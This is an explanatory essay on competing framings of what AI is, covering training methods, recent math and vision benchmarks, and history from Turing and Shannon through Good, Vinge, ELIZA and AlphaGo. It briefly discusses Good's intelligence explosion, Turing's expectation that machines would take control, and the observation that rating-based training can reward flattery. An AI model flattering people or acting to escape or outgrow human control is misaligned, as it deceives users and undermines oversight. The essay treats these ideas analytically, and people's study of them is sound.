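# What kind of thing is AI? Imitation of human minds, compressed experience, or superintelligence

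## What a framing is, and how today's systems are made

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems such as ChatGPT and Claude are programs built around a language model, which is a neural network that engineers train to predict text. How engineers build these systems is fairly well known, but people disagree about what kind of thing they are and have given three main answers. Some describe present AI as an imitation of human minds, and some as a compressed record of human experience. Others describe it as a superintelligence, a system far better than people at nearly every intellectual task, that is either on its way or already here. A rival camp rejects the starting point of all three answers and sees AI as a cultural technology, a tool like writing or print that changes how people pass on what they know.

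OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shows why people can disagree so much about this. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave five AI systems 68 unsolved problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. The systems worked without human guidance, on a budget of $300 per problem. An answer counted only if it proved or disproved the conjecture in Lean, a programming language whose software checks every step of a mathematical argument. Four of the systems solved nothing, and Astra scored 3%, or two problems. That is not a lot, but Bloom had picked the problems for their interest and difficulty from a list of 652 unsolved ones.

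Astra also misreads some pictures. *Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (2026) presents a test of 522 questions about images and short videos, which the company Elorian built with the data firm Scale AI. People got 93.1% of the questions right, and Astra got 53.6%, the best score of any model. One question is which way the wind is blowing in a picture of a striped flag on a pole. The wind is blowing toward the camera, but Astra answered all three times that it was blowing from right to left across the frame. Shown a photograph of a library shelf with gaps in it, Astra answered all three times that two more books would not fit.

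### Four readings of the same model

Someone who thinks of Astra as an imitation of human minds can easily explain the proofs. Mathematicians write their arguments down, the model learned from that writing, and a good enough copy of how mathematicians argue will sometimes reach a new result. Astra's failure with the flag is harder to explain, because an imitation of a person should fail where people fail. A defender can reply that the model imitates what people write, and that people hardly ever write down how they can tell a flag is blowing toward them. That reply is reasonable, but it changes the claim from imitating human minds to imitating human writing.

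Models also do better than people on some questions about pictures. *HumanVQA* (2026), which compared people and models on the same picture questions, found eighteen that all eleven strong models answered correctly but at most half of the participants did, even when people knew the question in advance. Nine of the eighteen came from V\*, a set of questions about small details in large pictures.

The idea of compressed experience fits the proofs better. Nobody can read all of mathematics, and an open problem may need a technique from one corner of the subject and a lemma from another. A more famous case points the same way. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a question from 1859 about how the prime numbers are spread, which he had found together with Anthropic's model Claude. Torres (2026), in *A claimed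 proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, passes on a remark by the number theorist Filippo Nuccio that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. (The model behind that proof was an unreleased one, according to Häggström (2026), in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*, so nobody should assume that it misreads flags as Astra does.)

On this view, the flag goes wrong because the record contains too little relevant material. Elorian gives a similar explanation, that model research has concentrated on code, mathematics, books and exam questions. But "it wasn't in the record" can explain any failure after it happens. To predict anything, a supporter of this framing has to say in advance what the record lacks.

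The two Erdős solutions also don't show that the model was drawing on a store. Adamczewski and Bloom controlled for cost and human help, but not for how much of a solution was already in print. They cite the mathematician Terence Tao, who describes a range of cases. At one end a model reproduces a published solution, and toward the other it recombines known techniques in a way that counts as real research. It can be hard to judge where a given solution falls on that range.

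People who expect superintelligence see the proofs as evidence that it is coming and the flag as a gap that will close. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for years about the dangers of advanced AI, as writing that the Riemann hypothesis was the one mathematical result people had named in advance as the canary in the coal mine. Believers can add that the gap is already closing, since Claude Opus 5 scored 30.5% on Elorian's test and its successor, Opus 5.5, scored 44.6%. But a general ability should already have covered bookshelves. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) leaves both possibilities open. The proof may mean that superintelligence is terrifyingly near, or the skill may hardly extend beyond mathematics and coding, so that models solve the toughest problems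 but struggle to plan a wedding.

The cultural-technology camp would look at everything around the model. *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude* (Marcus, 2026) provides material for this reading, though the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus is arguing against hype in general. The proof took months of guidance from an exceptional mathematician. It also relied on Lean and on Mathlib, a library of over two million lines of formal mathematics written by hundreds, perhaps thousands, of people. This is a fair point about credit, but a limited one. In a statement that Mowshowitz quotes at length, Alpöge says he steered Claude to the right setting and Claude then far outpaced him near the end. And in the Erdős test, the tools and the written record were available, but no mathematician gave guidance. As for the flag, a tool that passes on shared knowledge will be weak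 on whatever people never need to pass on, because each of them learns it alone in childhood.

### Framings, metaphors and analogies

Each of these readings is a framing, a description of what AI is that leads people to expect some behaviours and overlook others. A framing can be a metaphor, an analogy or a literal description, and many arguments about AI come from mistaking one for another.

A metaphor describes one thing as if it were another. A well-known example is "stochastic parrot", a dismissive name for a language model that implies it strings words together by chance and statistics. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) used the phrase to make fun of people who still believe it. Many readers took the title at face value and scolded him for belittling the models, so he had to add a note. Nobody can check whether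 a model "is a parrot" until someone specifies which features of parrots it is supposed to share.

An analogy spells out how the parts of one case relate to each other as the parts of another do, so a critic can test each correspondence. Within days of the Riemann proof, Yudkowsky and Marcus had each offered one. Yudkowsky compared the proof to a private company announcing a million tons of uranium at 15% enrichment, which is not weapons grade, though the same process may take it to 90%. Marcus compared it to Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 with brute force and led to little else. The two analogies produce opposite expectations from the same event, and each has a weakness. Deep Blue played only chess, whereas OpenAI advertises the same GPT-6 Astra for filling in tax forms. Yudkowsky's analogy requires the step from proving theorems to improving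 AI to be more of the same process. That is less obvious than it is for uranium, because Lean can check a proof but nothing comparable can check a research direction.

A literal description is true or false as it stands. "Engineers trained this network to predict text" is literal. "This system is a superintelligence" is also literal, because either the system is far better than people at nearly every intellectual task or it isn't. A score of 53.6% on questions about everyday scenes counts against it. The other framings are partly literal and partly figurative. A language model can literally serve to compress text, but calling it a digest of human experience stretches the word "experience".

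Four questions bring out where the framings really differ:

1. Where does the ability come from?
2. What limits it?
3. Which errors should people expect?
4. What does the description imply about human intelligence?

The question about errors is the most useful, because any framing can account for a success after the fact. People tend to skip the question about human intelligence, which can be uncomfortable. If a compressed record of what people already knew can settle an Erdős problem, then either much mathematical research consists of recombining known material, or the model does more than compress.

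### How engineers build a current system

Engineers start with a neural network, a huge collection of adjustable numbers, called weights, together with fixed rules for turning an input into an output. At first the weights are random and the output is nonsense. The engineers gather an enormous amount of text (web pages, books, computer code) and cut it into tokens, the units that a language model reads and predicts, usually a word or part of one. The network receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A training program then checks the probability the network gave to the token that actually came next. The lower that probability, the larger the penalty, and the program adjusts all the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the penalty. It repeats this over trillions of tokens.

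That stage is called pretraining, and it produces a base model. A base model continues text, which limits its usefulness. Given a question, it may well produce more questions instead of an answer, because questions often come in lists. To handle images, developers commonly cut each one into small patches and convert these into inputs of the same form as tokens, so that one network can process both text and images.

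Engineers turn the network into an assistant by training it further on examples of good answers. People write requests along with the responses a helpful assistant would give, or have another model draft them, and the network learns to predict those responses token by token, as before. This stage uses a tiny amount of text compared with pretraining, but it greatly changes the model's behaviour, so that it now answers questions.

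Writing good answers is slow, though, and people can often recognise a better answer than they could write. So developers also ask raters to pick the better of two responses to the same request. Engineers typically train a separate network to predict these choices, and its predictions serve as the score in reinforcement learning, a kind of training that makes actions more likely when they earn a high score. The model learns to produce what raters prefer, which includes accuracy and clarity but can also include flattery.

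For some tasks, a program can check the model's answers instead of a rater, by running code against tests, comparing a number with an answer key or verifying a proof in Lean. Engineers let the model make many attempts at each problem, usually with long written working before the answer, and training strengthens the tendencies that led to correct results. The target in pretraining is always an existing text, but here the model can reach a result by any route that passes the check, even if no person has written a similar solution before.

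Finally, engineers connect the model to tools and let it work as an agent. A surrounding program, often called a harness, reads the model's output for commands such as a web search, carries them out and adds the results to the model's next input. This loop can repeat many times. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), the paper behind Elorian's test, reports that Anthropic's harness Claude Code, running the model Opus 5, took a median of 67 steps on tasks it got right and 81 on tasks it got wrong. The weights stay fixed during this use, but developers also train models with reinforcement learning inside such loops, so the stages overlap.

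A harness changes what a system can do, but unevenly. The same paper compared four models with and without a harness on 387 visual tasks. With the harness, misjudgements of size, distance or fit fell from 137 to 105. Cases where a model assumed that things overlapping in the picture were lined up in real space went from 102 to 101. Tools plausibly help a model measure a picture more carefully, but they seem to do very little to stop it mistaking layout on the page for depth.

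Each framing treats a different part of this process as essential. People who see AI as imitation emphasize the training on human text and on examples of good answers, and treat ratings as a final refinement. People who see it as compressed experience think the model learns nearly everything in pretraining, and that the later stages teach it to produce what it has already learned. Those who expect superintelligence care most about reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, because human examples no longer set the target there, and about agents, because they can act on the world. The cultural-technology camp looks beyond training to the people who wrote the text and the people who use the result.

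OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of the model, credits pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment work together, but does not separate their contributions. Yudkowsky and Marcus, who agree on little else, both attribute AI's success in mathematics largely to machines being able to check the answers. They disagree about how many other tasks can be checked this way. Yudkowsky thinks making better AI is one of them, while Marcus thinks checking is hard almost everywhere outside mathematics.

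### Why "it predicts the next token" settles so little

Language models are pretrained to predict the next token. People often cite this fact to end the discussion of what kind of thing AI is, but it describes only the training objective. It leaves open how the trained network makes its predictions, because training scores only the output, and any internal process that produces good output will do.

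If the training text contains many addition problems, a network can lower its penalty by memorizing the ones it has seen. But there are 810 billion pairs of six-digit numbers, so it will eventually run out of storage. A network that gets most new sums right must contain a procedure for adding, or perhaps several rough procedures that together usually produce the right digits. Wherever different procedures give the same answer, they get the same low penalty, so we can't tell from the objective alone which of them the network has learned.

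After reinforcement learning, the slogan no longer fully describes even the training objective, because training no longer rewards the model only for matching existing text. The model still produces one token at a time, but this is now a format for its output, much as a person types one letter at a time.

The eleven strong models in *HumanVQA* all generate their answers token by token, but their failures are mostly scattered. Of the 518 questions that at least 85% of participants answered correctly, only two were missed by nine or more of the models. This is some evidence that generating answers token by token doesn't determine how a model processes a picture, since otherwise the models should fail on the same ones. Three models from three companies did give the same wrong answer about the flag in Elorian's showcase, but Elorian chose those examples for display. Differences in training data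 or network design may well explain the scatter, but in that case knowing the shared objective would not be enough to predict which pictures a given model will misread.

People also make the opposite mistake of inferring from a correct result that the model reached it as a person would. In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities certified Alpöge's 17 million lines of code within a day. They confirmed that the code proves exactly the statement in Mathlib and ran the proof through several independent checkers. They didn't need to know how Claude had found the argument, so their checks can't show whether Claude recalled, recombined or invented the steps.

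Testers can narrow the options by varying the task. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains easy questions in families of four close variants, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try, but the average fell to about 86% when they had to get all the variants right on repeated tries. The questions were developed from ones that some model had already failed, so the drop probably overstates how unreliable models are on easy tasks in general. Still, a network that always used one sound method for counting mugs would not lose count when the wording changed a little. To find out what the models use instead, researchers have to trace their computations.

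## 1950–1993: Machines that imitate, predict or surpass people

All three framings are older than the systems they now describe. By the end of 1965, Alan Turing had proposed judging a machine by how well it imitates a person, Claude Shannon and Ray Solomonoff had worked out much of the theory of prediction, and I. J. Good had argued that machines would far surpass human intelligence. All four had to argue from principle because they had no chatbots to study, which makes their assumptions fairly easy to see.

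### Turing's imitation game

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) opens with the question "Can machines think?" but soon replaces it with a game. To answer the original question, he would have had to define "machine" and "think". If he took the definitions from ordinary usage, the answer would depend on an opinion poll, which he thought absurd.

In Turing's game, an interrogator in a separate room questions a man and a woman, known only as X and Y, and tries to work out which is the woman. They type their answers so that their voices don't identify them. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, while the woman tries to help. Turing then asks whether the interrogator will be wrong as often when a machine takes the man's part. Later in the paper, he lets a man take the woman's part. This version is close to what people now call the Turing test, in which an interrogator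 has to tell a person from a machine.

Typing separates intellectual abilities from physical ones, and the interrogator can still ask about almost anything. In one of Turing's sample exchanges, the interrogator asks for the sum of 34,957 and 70,764. After about 30 seconds, the player answers 105,621, which is 100 too low. An instant, correct answer would look suspicious, so a good player needs human weaknesses as well as strengths.

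Turing saw that the imitation game might be unfair to machines. A man pretending to be a calculating machine would give himself away with his slow arithmetic, and a machine might likewise think in its own way and still lose. Turing called this objection very strong, but replied that nobody needs to worry about it if a machine does play well. That seems right, but it means that losing the game proves little. The game also can't measure any ability beyond the human level, because a machine would do best to hide such ability. Even a proof of the Riemann hypothesis could give it away.

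Turing forecast in 1950 that in about fifty years, computers with about 10⁹ binary digits of storage would play the imitation game well enough that an average interrogator would have at most a 70% chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes. Guessing would give 50%. No program had done this by 2000, and convincing results came only with the language models of the 2020s. Turing also expected that by the end of the century people could speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted, but people who do so in 2026 can still expect disagreement.

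The game doesn't show how to build the machine. Turing estimated that sixty programmers, working at his own rate, might write the program in fifty years if they threw nothing away. He wanted a faster method, and suggested writing a program that simulates a child's mind and then teaching it. Rewards would make the machine more likely to repeat what it had just done, and punishments less likely. This is reinforcement learning in outline, and Turing already saw its main weakness, which is that rewards and punishments carry very little information, roughly one item each. The teacher therefore also needs another channel, such as a language. He expected the teacher to remain largely ignorant of what was going on inside the pupil, much as engineers are with current models.

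Turing expected a machine's ability to come mostly from its education, and he proposed to test the result by imitation. He compared the human mind to an onion. Each function that we can explain mechanically is a skin to peel off, and perhaps nothing remains after the last skin. He admitted that this was not an argument, but thought it might help produce belief. His friend Robin Gandy, a logician, recalled that Turing wrote the paper quickly and with enjoyment, and meant it more as propaganda than as philosophy.

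### The Dartmouth conjecture and the choice of a name

Five years later, *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955) asked for support for ten men to study the subject for two months at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire. The plan was based on the conjecture that learning, and every other feature of intelligence, can in principle be described so precisely that a machine could simulate it.

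The Dartmouth group wanted to describe the features of intelligence, whereas Turing required only that a machine give convincing answers, however it produced them. The group thought the main obstacle was people's inability to write good enough programs, more than computers' limited speed and memory.

Today's systems haven't proved the conjecture as the group worded it. Engineers wrote down a training procedure, and the network learned from examples how to translate a poem or find a proof, without anyone writing a precise account of how to do either. The conjecture may still be true, but engineers made a lot of progress without relying on it. The proposal's seven topics for study did, however, include how to arrange artificial neurons so that they form concepts.

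Another topic was self-improvement, which the group thought a truly intelligent machine would probably carry out. Shannon, whose work on prediction had appeared four years earlier, was one of the four authors. In 1955, the same few people could work on imitating, predicting and surpassing people, with little division into rival camps.

Historians and critics still argue about why the group called the subject "artificial intelligence". The harshest of them, the linguist Emily Bender (2026), writes in *Artificial Intelligence* that it was a marketing term from the start. She argues that it grouped unrelated problems together, appealed to a funder and kept a distance from cybernetics, the neighbouring field around the mathematician Norbert Wiener. The Wikipedia article *Dartmouth workshop* gives a more personal motive, the wish to avoid either accepting Wiener as a guru or having to argue with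 him. The article also says that John McCarthy approached the Rockefeller Foundation for money in early 1955, and that in June he and Shannon met one of its directors, who doubted that the foundation would fund such a visionary project.

These motives are compatible, and all of them probably played a part. The disagreement is over what they imply. Bender concludes that the name has never picked out a coherent set of technologies, and that the systems it covers are separate and purpose-built. The list of topics supports the first point, since it runs from the theory of computation to creativity. The second point is true of a chess program and a program that predicts protein shapes. It is less true of GPT-6 Astra, which attempts proofs, pictures and tax forms with one model, so a name chosen for its appeal can still fit systems built later.

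Bender also objects that the Dartmouth group avoided having to support its central claim by calling it a conjecture. Turing had already defended the use of conjectures, arguing that they suggest useful research and do no harm as long as the writer marks them as conjectures. The Dartmouth group did mark its claim, but the claim was about what is possible "in principle" and set no deadline, so a disappointing summer could not have refuted it.

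### Shannon's guessing game

Shannon, a mathematician at Bell Telephone Laboratories, approached language as a problem of sending messages. He defined the entropy of a language such as English as the average number of binary digits, or bits, needed per letter when the language is encoded as efficiently as possible.

Counting letters gives a first estimate of how much information each letter of English carries. If all 26 letters were equally likely and independent, each would carry 4.7 bits. But E is much more common than Z, and accounting for such differences lowers the figure to 4.14. Knowing the previous letter lowers it to 3.56, and knowing the previous two to about 3.3. The published frequency tables went no further, and no table could capture the influence of a whole sentence. Shannon realised that anyone who speaks English knows an enormous amount about its statistics without being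 able to state it. In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), he therefore used a person instead of a table to estimate the figure.

The basic game goes like this:

1. The experimenter chooses a passage that the player has not seen.
2. The player guesses the first character, which may be any of the 26 letters or a space.
3. If the guess is right, the player writes a dash. If it is wrong, the experimenter reveals the correct character and the player writes that down.
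4. The player, who always knows the text so far, guesses the next character, and so on to the end.

In one run the player guessed 89 of 129 characters correctly, or 69%. Most of the mistakes came at the beginning of words and syllables, where the text could have continued in several ways.

The player ends up with a line made mostly of dashes. Shannon pointed out that this line contains exactly the same information as the passage, though it seems to contain much less. Suppose the player has a mathematically identical twin, who always makes the same guess in the same situation. Given only the line, the twin can recover the whole passage by guessing from the beginning, because a dash means the guess is right and a letter corrects a wrong one. Better guessing means more dashes and a shorter message. A good predictor can therefore serve as a good compressor, which matters a great deal for language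 models.

Shannon had the player keep guessing until each character was right, and counted the guesses. In a sample of 102 characters, the player needed one guess for 79, two for 8, and more than five for 8. Shannon then ran a larger test on extracts from a biography of Thomas Jefferson. When the player could see the preceding 100 characters, the first guess at the next one was right 80 times out of 100.

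Let qᵢ be the share of characters that the player gets on guess number i. Shannon proved that the entropy lies between two sums:

Σ i(qᵢ − qᵢ₊₁) log₂ i ≤ entropy ≤ −Σ qᵢ log₂ qᵢ

The upper bound is the average number of bits per character needed to send the guess numbers, ignoring any pattern in their order. The twin can rebuild the text from those numbers, so the text can't require more bits than they do. The lower bound is the least uncertainty that could produce the same shares of correct first guesses, second guesses and so on. It assumes that every context leaves some number of letters equally likely and rules out the rest. If a player got half the characters on the first guess and half on the second, both bounds would equal one bit per character.

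With 100 characters known, the bounds were 0.6 and 1.3 bits per letter, which is about as much uncertainty as choosing among 1.5 to 2.5 equally likely letters. Shannon acknowledged that he had used small samples from one book and that the lower bound strictly holds only for an ideal predictor, but rough calculations left him fairly confident in the bounds apart from sampling error.

Shannon also tried the game backwards, with the player guessing each letter from the ones that follow it. This felt much harder, but correct first guesses fell only from 70 to 66 out of 100, so how hard a prediction felt was a poor guide to how well people made it.

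Perfect play in Turing's imitation game means passing for a person, but the limit in Shannon's guessing game is the uncertainty left in the text itself, and a machine could get closer to that limit than any person does. The penalty that engineers reduce in pretraining is a version of the same measure, applied to tokens instead of letters.

### Solomonoff and the shortest explanation

Shannon took the player's skill for granted. Ray Solomonoff, who attended the Dartmouth workshop, asked what the best possible player would do and published his answer in 1964.

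Suppose you have seen a thousand digits, alternating 0 and 1 and ending in 1. Many computer programs would print those digits and then continue. A very short one prints "01" over and over, so its next digit is 0. A much longer one contains all thousand digits written out, followed by an extra 1. Solomonoff's rule gives each program that prints the digits seen so far a weight of 2^(−length), with the length measured in bits. The probability that the next digit is 0 is the share of the total weight that comes from programs that print 0 next.

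Every additional bit halves a program's weight. If the short program takes 50 bits and the long one 1,050, the short one has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ times the weight. The best prediction comes from the shortest explanation in this sense, although longer explanations still have a tiny weight.

The digits of π show why this goes further than counting letters. A frequency table shows no pattern in them, so encoding each digit takes about 3.3 bits, as many as a random one. But a short program can calculate them all. Anyone who wants to predict them well has to find the process that produces them. People who think a language model can learn something about the world just by predicting text rely on the same idea.

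However, nobody can run Solomonoff's method, because adding up the weights requires knowing which programs will eventually print the right digits, and no procedure can determine that for every program that is still running. The method makes only a limited total error on data from any process that a computer can simulate, but this guarantee doesn't apply to a neural network trained on a finite amount of text. Experiments are needed to find out how closely such a network approaches the ideal predictor.

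### Good's intelligence explosion

Turing had also expected machines to overtake people. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, quotes him as writing in 1951 that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" and that people should expect them to take control. The statistician I. J. Good supplied a mechanism, first in 1959 and then in a better-known article of 1965. The argument runs as follows:

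1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
4. The better machines could design better ones again, and this "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind.

This argument does not show that a machine that designs better than people can also design something better than itself. The philosopher Chalmers (2010) supplies the missing step in *The Singularity*. If people designed the first such machine, then it is as good as something people can design. Because the machine is a better designer than people, it can design something better than anything they can, and therefore better than itself. The same reasoning then applies to its successor.

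This gives an endless series of improvements, but their total can still be limited. If the first machine improves on its maker by ten points on some scale, the next by five, and each later gain is half the one before, the total never passes twenty. Good's conclusion that there would be an intelligence explosion requires the gains to stay large, and his premises don't ensure that.

Chalmers also admits to assuming that intelligence can be measured and compared between systems. Astra's uneven results cast doubt on that assumption. They are also a problem for Good's definition, which requires superiority at everything. But the argument doesn't require a machine that meets this definition. A machine that was far better than people only at designing machines could start the process, even if it was bad at other tasks, such as reading flags.

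Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, expected such a machine to rely heavily on imitation. He thought that designing it would require a better understanding of the human brain or human thought, and that it would probably contain "vast artificial neural circuitry". In a passage collected in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's*, he also suggests that the evolutionary function of meaning may be economy, which is a sort of compression. He thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, but nobody did.

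Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, made the idea famous as "the Singularity". In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. A critic had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had already been making such claims for thirty years, so Vinge gave specific dates, writing that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030, which is still four years away as of December 2026.

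Vinge's case was broader than Good's. He thought superhuman intelligence might arise in a computer, but also in a large network together with its users, a person closely connected to a computer, or a person with a biologically improved brain. Good had called the ultraintelligent machine the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control. Vinge was less comfortable about the result, and replied that such a machine would not be our tool, any more than humans are the tools of rabbits.

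The date rested largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware. In 2010, Chalmers thought this was a poor guide because the bottleneck was finding the right algorithms, and said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades. He traces another hardware argument, based only on speed, to a 1985 article by Solomonoff. If machines as capable as people take two years to double computing speed, the faster machines will take one year to double it again, then six months, and so on. If physics set no limit, speed would double infinitely many times within four years.

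Vinge himself considered a mind that only runs faster to be weakly superhuman. He asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed, would gain any human insight from a thousand years of living as a dog. He thought strong superhumanity would be something other than speed, but found it hard to say what.

### ELIZA and the wishful names

Meanwhile, a very simple program had shown how readily people see a mind in a machine. *ELIZA* (Weizenbaum, 1966) describes a program Weizenbaum wrote at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that replied to ordinary English sentences typed by users. In its best-known version, it played the kind of psychotherapist who mostly repeats a patient's statements as questions.

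ELIZA searched the user's sentence for keywords, each of which had rules for taking the sentence apart and putting together a reply. For example, one rule matched the pattern "you" followed later by "me". Given "It seems that you hate me", the program kept whatever stood between those two words and fitted it into a stock phrase to produce "What makes you think I hate you". It would do the same with any other word in place of "hate". If it found no keyword, it replied with an empty remark or something based on an earlier sentence.

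Weizenbaum also ranked ELIZA's keywords. In "I know everybody laughed at me", both "I" and "everybody" can be keywords, but a reply based on "I" would be dull. Weizenbaum noticed that people who say "everybody" usually have someone specific in mind, so he gave that word a higher rank, and ELIZA could ask who in particular the user was thinking of. His largest dictionary had about 50 keywords.

Weizenbaum chose a therapist because a therapist can seem to know nothing without arousing suspicion. If you tell a therapist that you went for a long boat ride and the therapist says "Tell me about boats", you assume the therapist has a reason for asking. Weizenbaum argued that the speaker supplies the knowledge and insight but credits the listener with them.

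Weizenbaum expected that people would stop believing ELIZA understood them once he explained how it worked, but they didn't. Bender recounts that Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to ELIZA in private, and that some psychologists were excited about using it to bring therapy to more people. The tendency to attribute understanding to a program that produces fluent language is now called the ELIZA effect.

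Bender goes a bit too far in taking ELIZA to show that the Turing test requires only simulated conversation. The ELIZA stories are anecdotes about people who were playing along, whereas Turing's interrogator is trying to expose the machine and could probably have exposed ELIZA by asking it to add two numbers. But the stories do give strong reason to distrust a weaker kind of evidence that people still rely on, the feeling during a conversation that something on the other side understands.

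Programmers could fool themselves as well. In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, McDermott (1976), an AI researcher who thought his field was on the border of crackpottery, criticized what he called wishful mnemonics. A researcher would name part of a program UNDERSTAND or GOAL, and then everyone, including the researcher, would read its output as understanding or as the pursuit of a goal. Envisioning's *Wishful Mnemonics* describes the fault as using such names without evidence that the component does what the name suggests. McDermott suggested calling the component G0034 instead and seeing whether anyone still found it convincing.

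He admitted to making the mistakes he ridiculed, as Ireson-Paine notes. Another of those mistakes was to treat a list of the faults in a program's first version as if it were a finished second version. People can make the same mistake when they predict that the next model will fix whatever the current one gets wrong.

If Bender is right about the Dartmouth proposal, the field's name, "artificial intelligence", was a wishful mnemonic from the beginning. Still, renaming a program removes only the bad evidence its name provided. A program renamed G0034 might really understand something, and someone would have to test it to find out.

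## 2009–2021: AI as a store of digested experience

The frequency tables that Shannon used stopped at groups of three letters. In 2006, Google released counts for sequences of up to five words, taken from a trillion words of web pages. With such counts, a program can play Shannon's guessing game without any rules of grammar. After "the cat sat on", it looks up which word came next most often. If it has no record of those four words together, it uses the last three.

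In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data* (2009), the Google researchers Halevy, Norvig and Pereira drew a general lesson from programs like this. They argued that "simple models and a lot of data" invariably beat more elaborate models with less data. One of them remembered the excitement, as a student, of having a collection of one million English words. A later collection taken from the web was a million times larger, and they thought its size more than made up for its many spelling mistakes and broken sentences.

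"The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data" drew its main evidence from translation and speech recognition. Programs had done better at these than at sorting documents by topic, which is an easier task, because people translate and transcribe every day for their own purposes and leave behind a huge number of examples. The translation programs of the time consisted mostly of long tables of memorized phrases, and researchers added general rules only where these worked better than memorizing, as with dates. The paper also describes a program by James Hays and Alexei Efros that removes an unwanted object or person from a photograph and fills the hole with pieces of other photographs. The program gave poor results when it had thousands of photographs to draw on but worked quite well with millions.

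The Google researchers used "simple" to mean "not elaborate" rather than having few adjustable numbers, or weights, as KDnuggets' *Do We Need More Training Data or More Complex Models?* (2015) points out. OpenAI's GPT-3 has 175 billion weights, according to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced it. GPT-3 is still simple in the 2009 sense, because its 96 layers all have much the same design and nobody wrote rules of grammar into them.

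In another respect, later language models went against the paper's advice, so its slogan has lasted better than its method. Halevy and colleagues recommended keeping all the detail in the data instead of summarizing it, and they distrusted abstract representations that don't correspond to words. A neural network summarizes its training data in such representations.

### AlphaGo and the human games

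Go is a board game in which two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid. DeepMind, an AI company owned by Google, built a Go program called AlphaGo. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes the program in detail.

AlphaGo began by imitating human players. A network learned to predict people's moves by training on 30 million positions from games on an online server. It predicted 57% of moves correctly in positions it had not seen. A copy of this network then played against earlier versions of itself, and training made it more likely to choose moves that had led to wins. After this training, the copy beat the original network in more than 80% of games.

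For AlphaGo in 2016, DeepMind also needed a network to judge who was winning. It first trained the network on the human games, but the network memorized their outcomes and did much worse on new games. The human record was too small for this task, so the team had AlphaGo play 30 million games against itself and took one position from each.

AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0 in October 2015. A later version beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, 4–1 in March 2016.

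In 2017, DeepMind dropped the human games altogether. AlphaGo Zero, the subject of Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, received the rules of Go and started with random moves. It improved by repeating this loop:

1. The network looks at a position, gives each possible move a probability and estimates who will win.
2. A search program uses those numbers to explore what might follow, with 1,600 simulations per move. It usually finds better moves than the network's first guess.
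3. The program plays a whole game against itself this way, and the rules determine the winner.
4. Training adjusts the network so that its first guesses come closer to the moves the search preferred, and its estimates come closer to the actual result.

A better network makes the search stronger, which gives the network better moves to learn from. After three days and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero won 100–0 against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol. DeepMind then trained a larger network for 40 days, over 29 million games. It won 89–11 against AlphaGo Master, which had first been trained on human games and had beaten top professionals 60–0 online.

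The 100–0 result doesn't isolate the effect of the human games, because AlphaGo Zero also had a better network design. Silver and colleagues came closer to isolating it by training the same design only to predict human moves. The resulting player was better than AlphaGo Zero at predicting professionals' moves, but it played worse, and AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours of starting to train.

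AlphaGo Zero mattered for the argument about what AI is because it learned from experience that was not human, so its network did not store a record of how people had played. Silver and colleagues had warned that data from experts may limit what a system can learn. AlphaGo Zero rediscovered corner sequences that professionals use, then came to play previously unknown variations more often. It also learned about ladders, long chains of forced captures, only late in training, whereas human beginners learn about them early.

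Silver and Hassabis (2017) wrote in *AlphaGo Zero* that the program had accumulated thousands of years of human knowledge in a few days. Measured in playing time, that is about right. Someone who played four games a day would need about 3,400 years to play 4.9 million games and about 20,000 years to play 29 million.

But experience is unusually easy to collect in Go. DeepMind could give the program the complete rules, so it could simulate any move and score any finished game without human help. Nobody can write down such rules for a conversation or a career.

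### Rao's "artificial time"

Venkatesh Rao's 2021 essay *Superhistory, Not Superintelligence* turned this kind of conversion into a general description of AI. Starting from the 2009 Google paper, it proposed thinking about AI in terms of time instead of intelligence. On this view, AI is "artificial time", a supply of experience that people can attach to their own minds. A person who uses it well becomes older, in a sense, even if the machine is not a genius.

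Rao's argument depends on training a model taking far more computing power than using it. Enormous computers digest vast records into a compact model, which can then often run on a phone or laptop. People can therefore draw on centuries of experience from their own devices.

People can't share experience with each other in this way. Someone who reads Rao's essay gets his conclusions, but not the years of input that led to them, and nobody can think with two lifetimes of raw data. Self-driving cars, by contrast, can pool every mile that any of them has driven. (Rao rejects the reply that institutions have always stored digested experience, on the ground that everything in them had to pass through individual human brains.)

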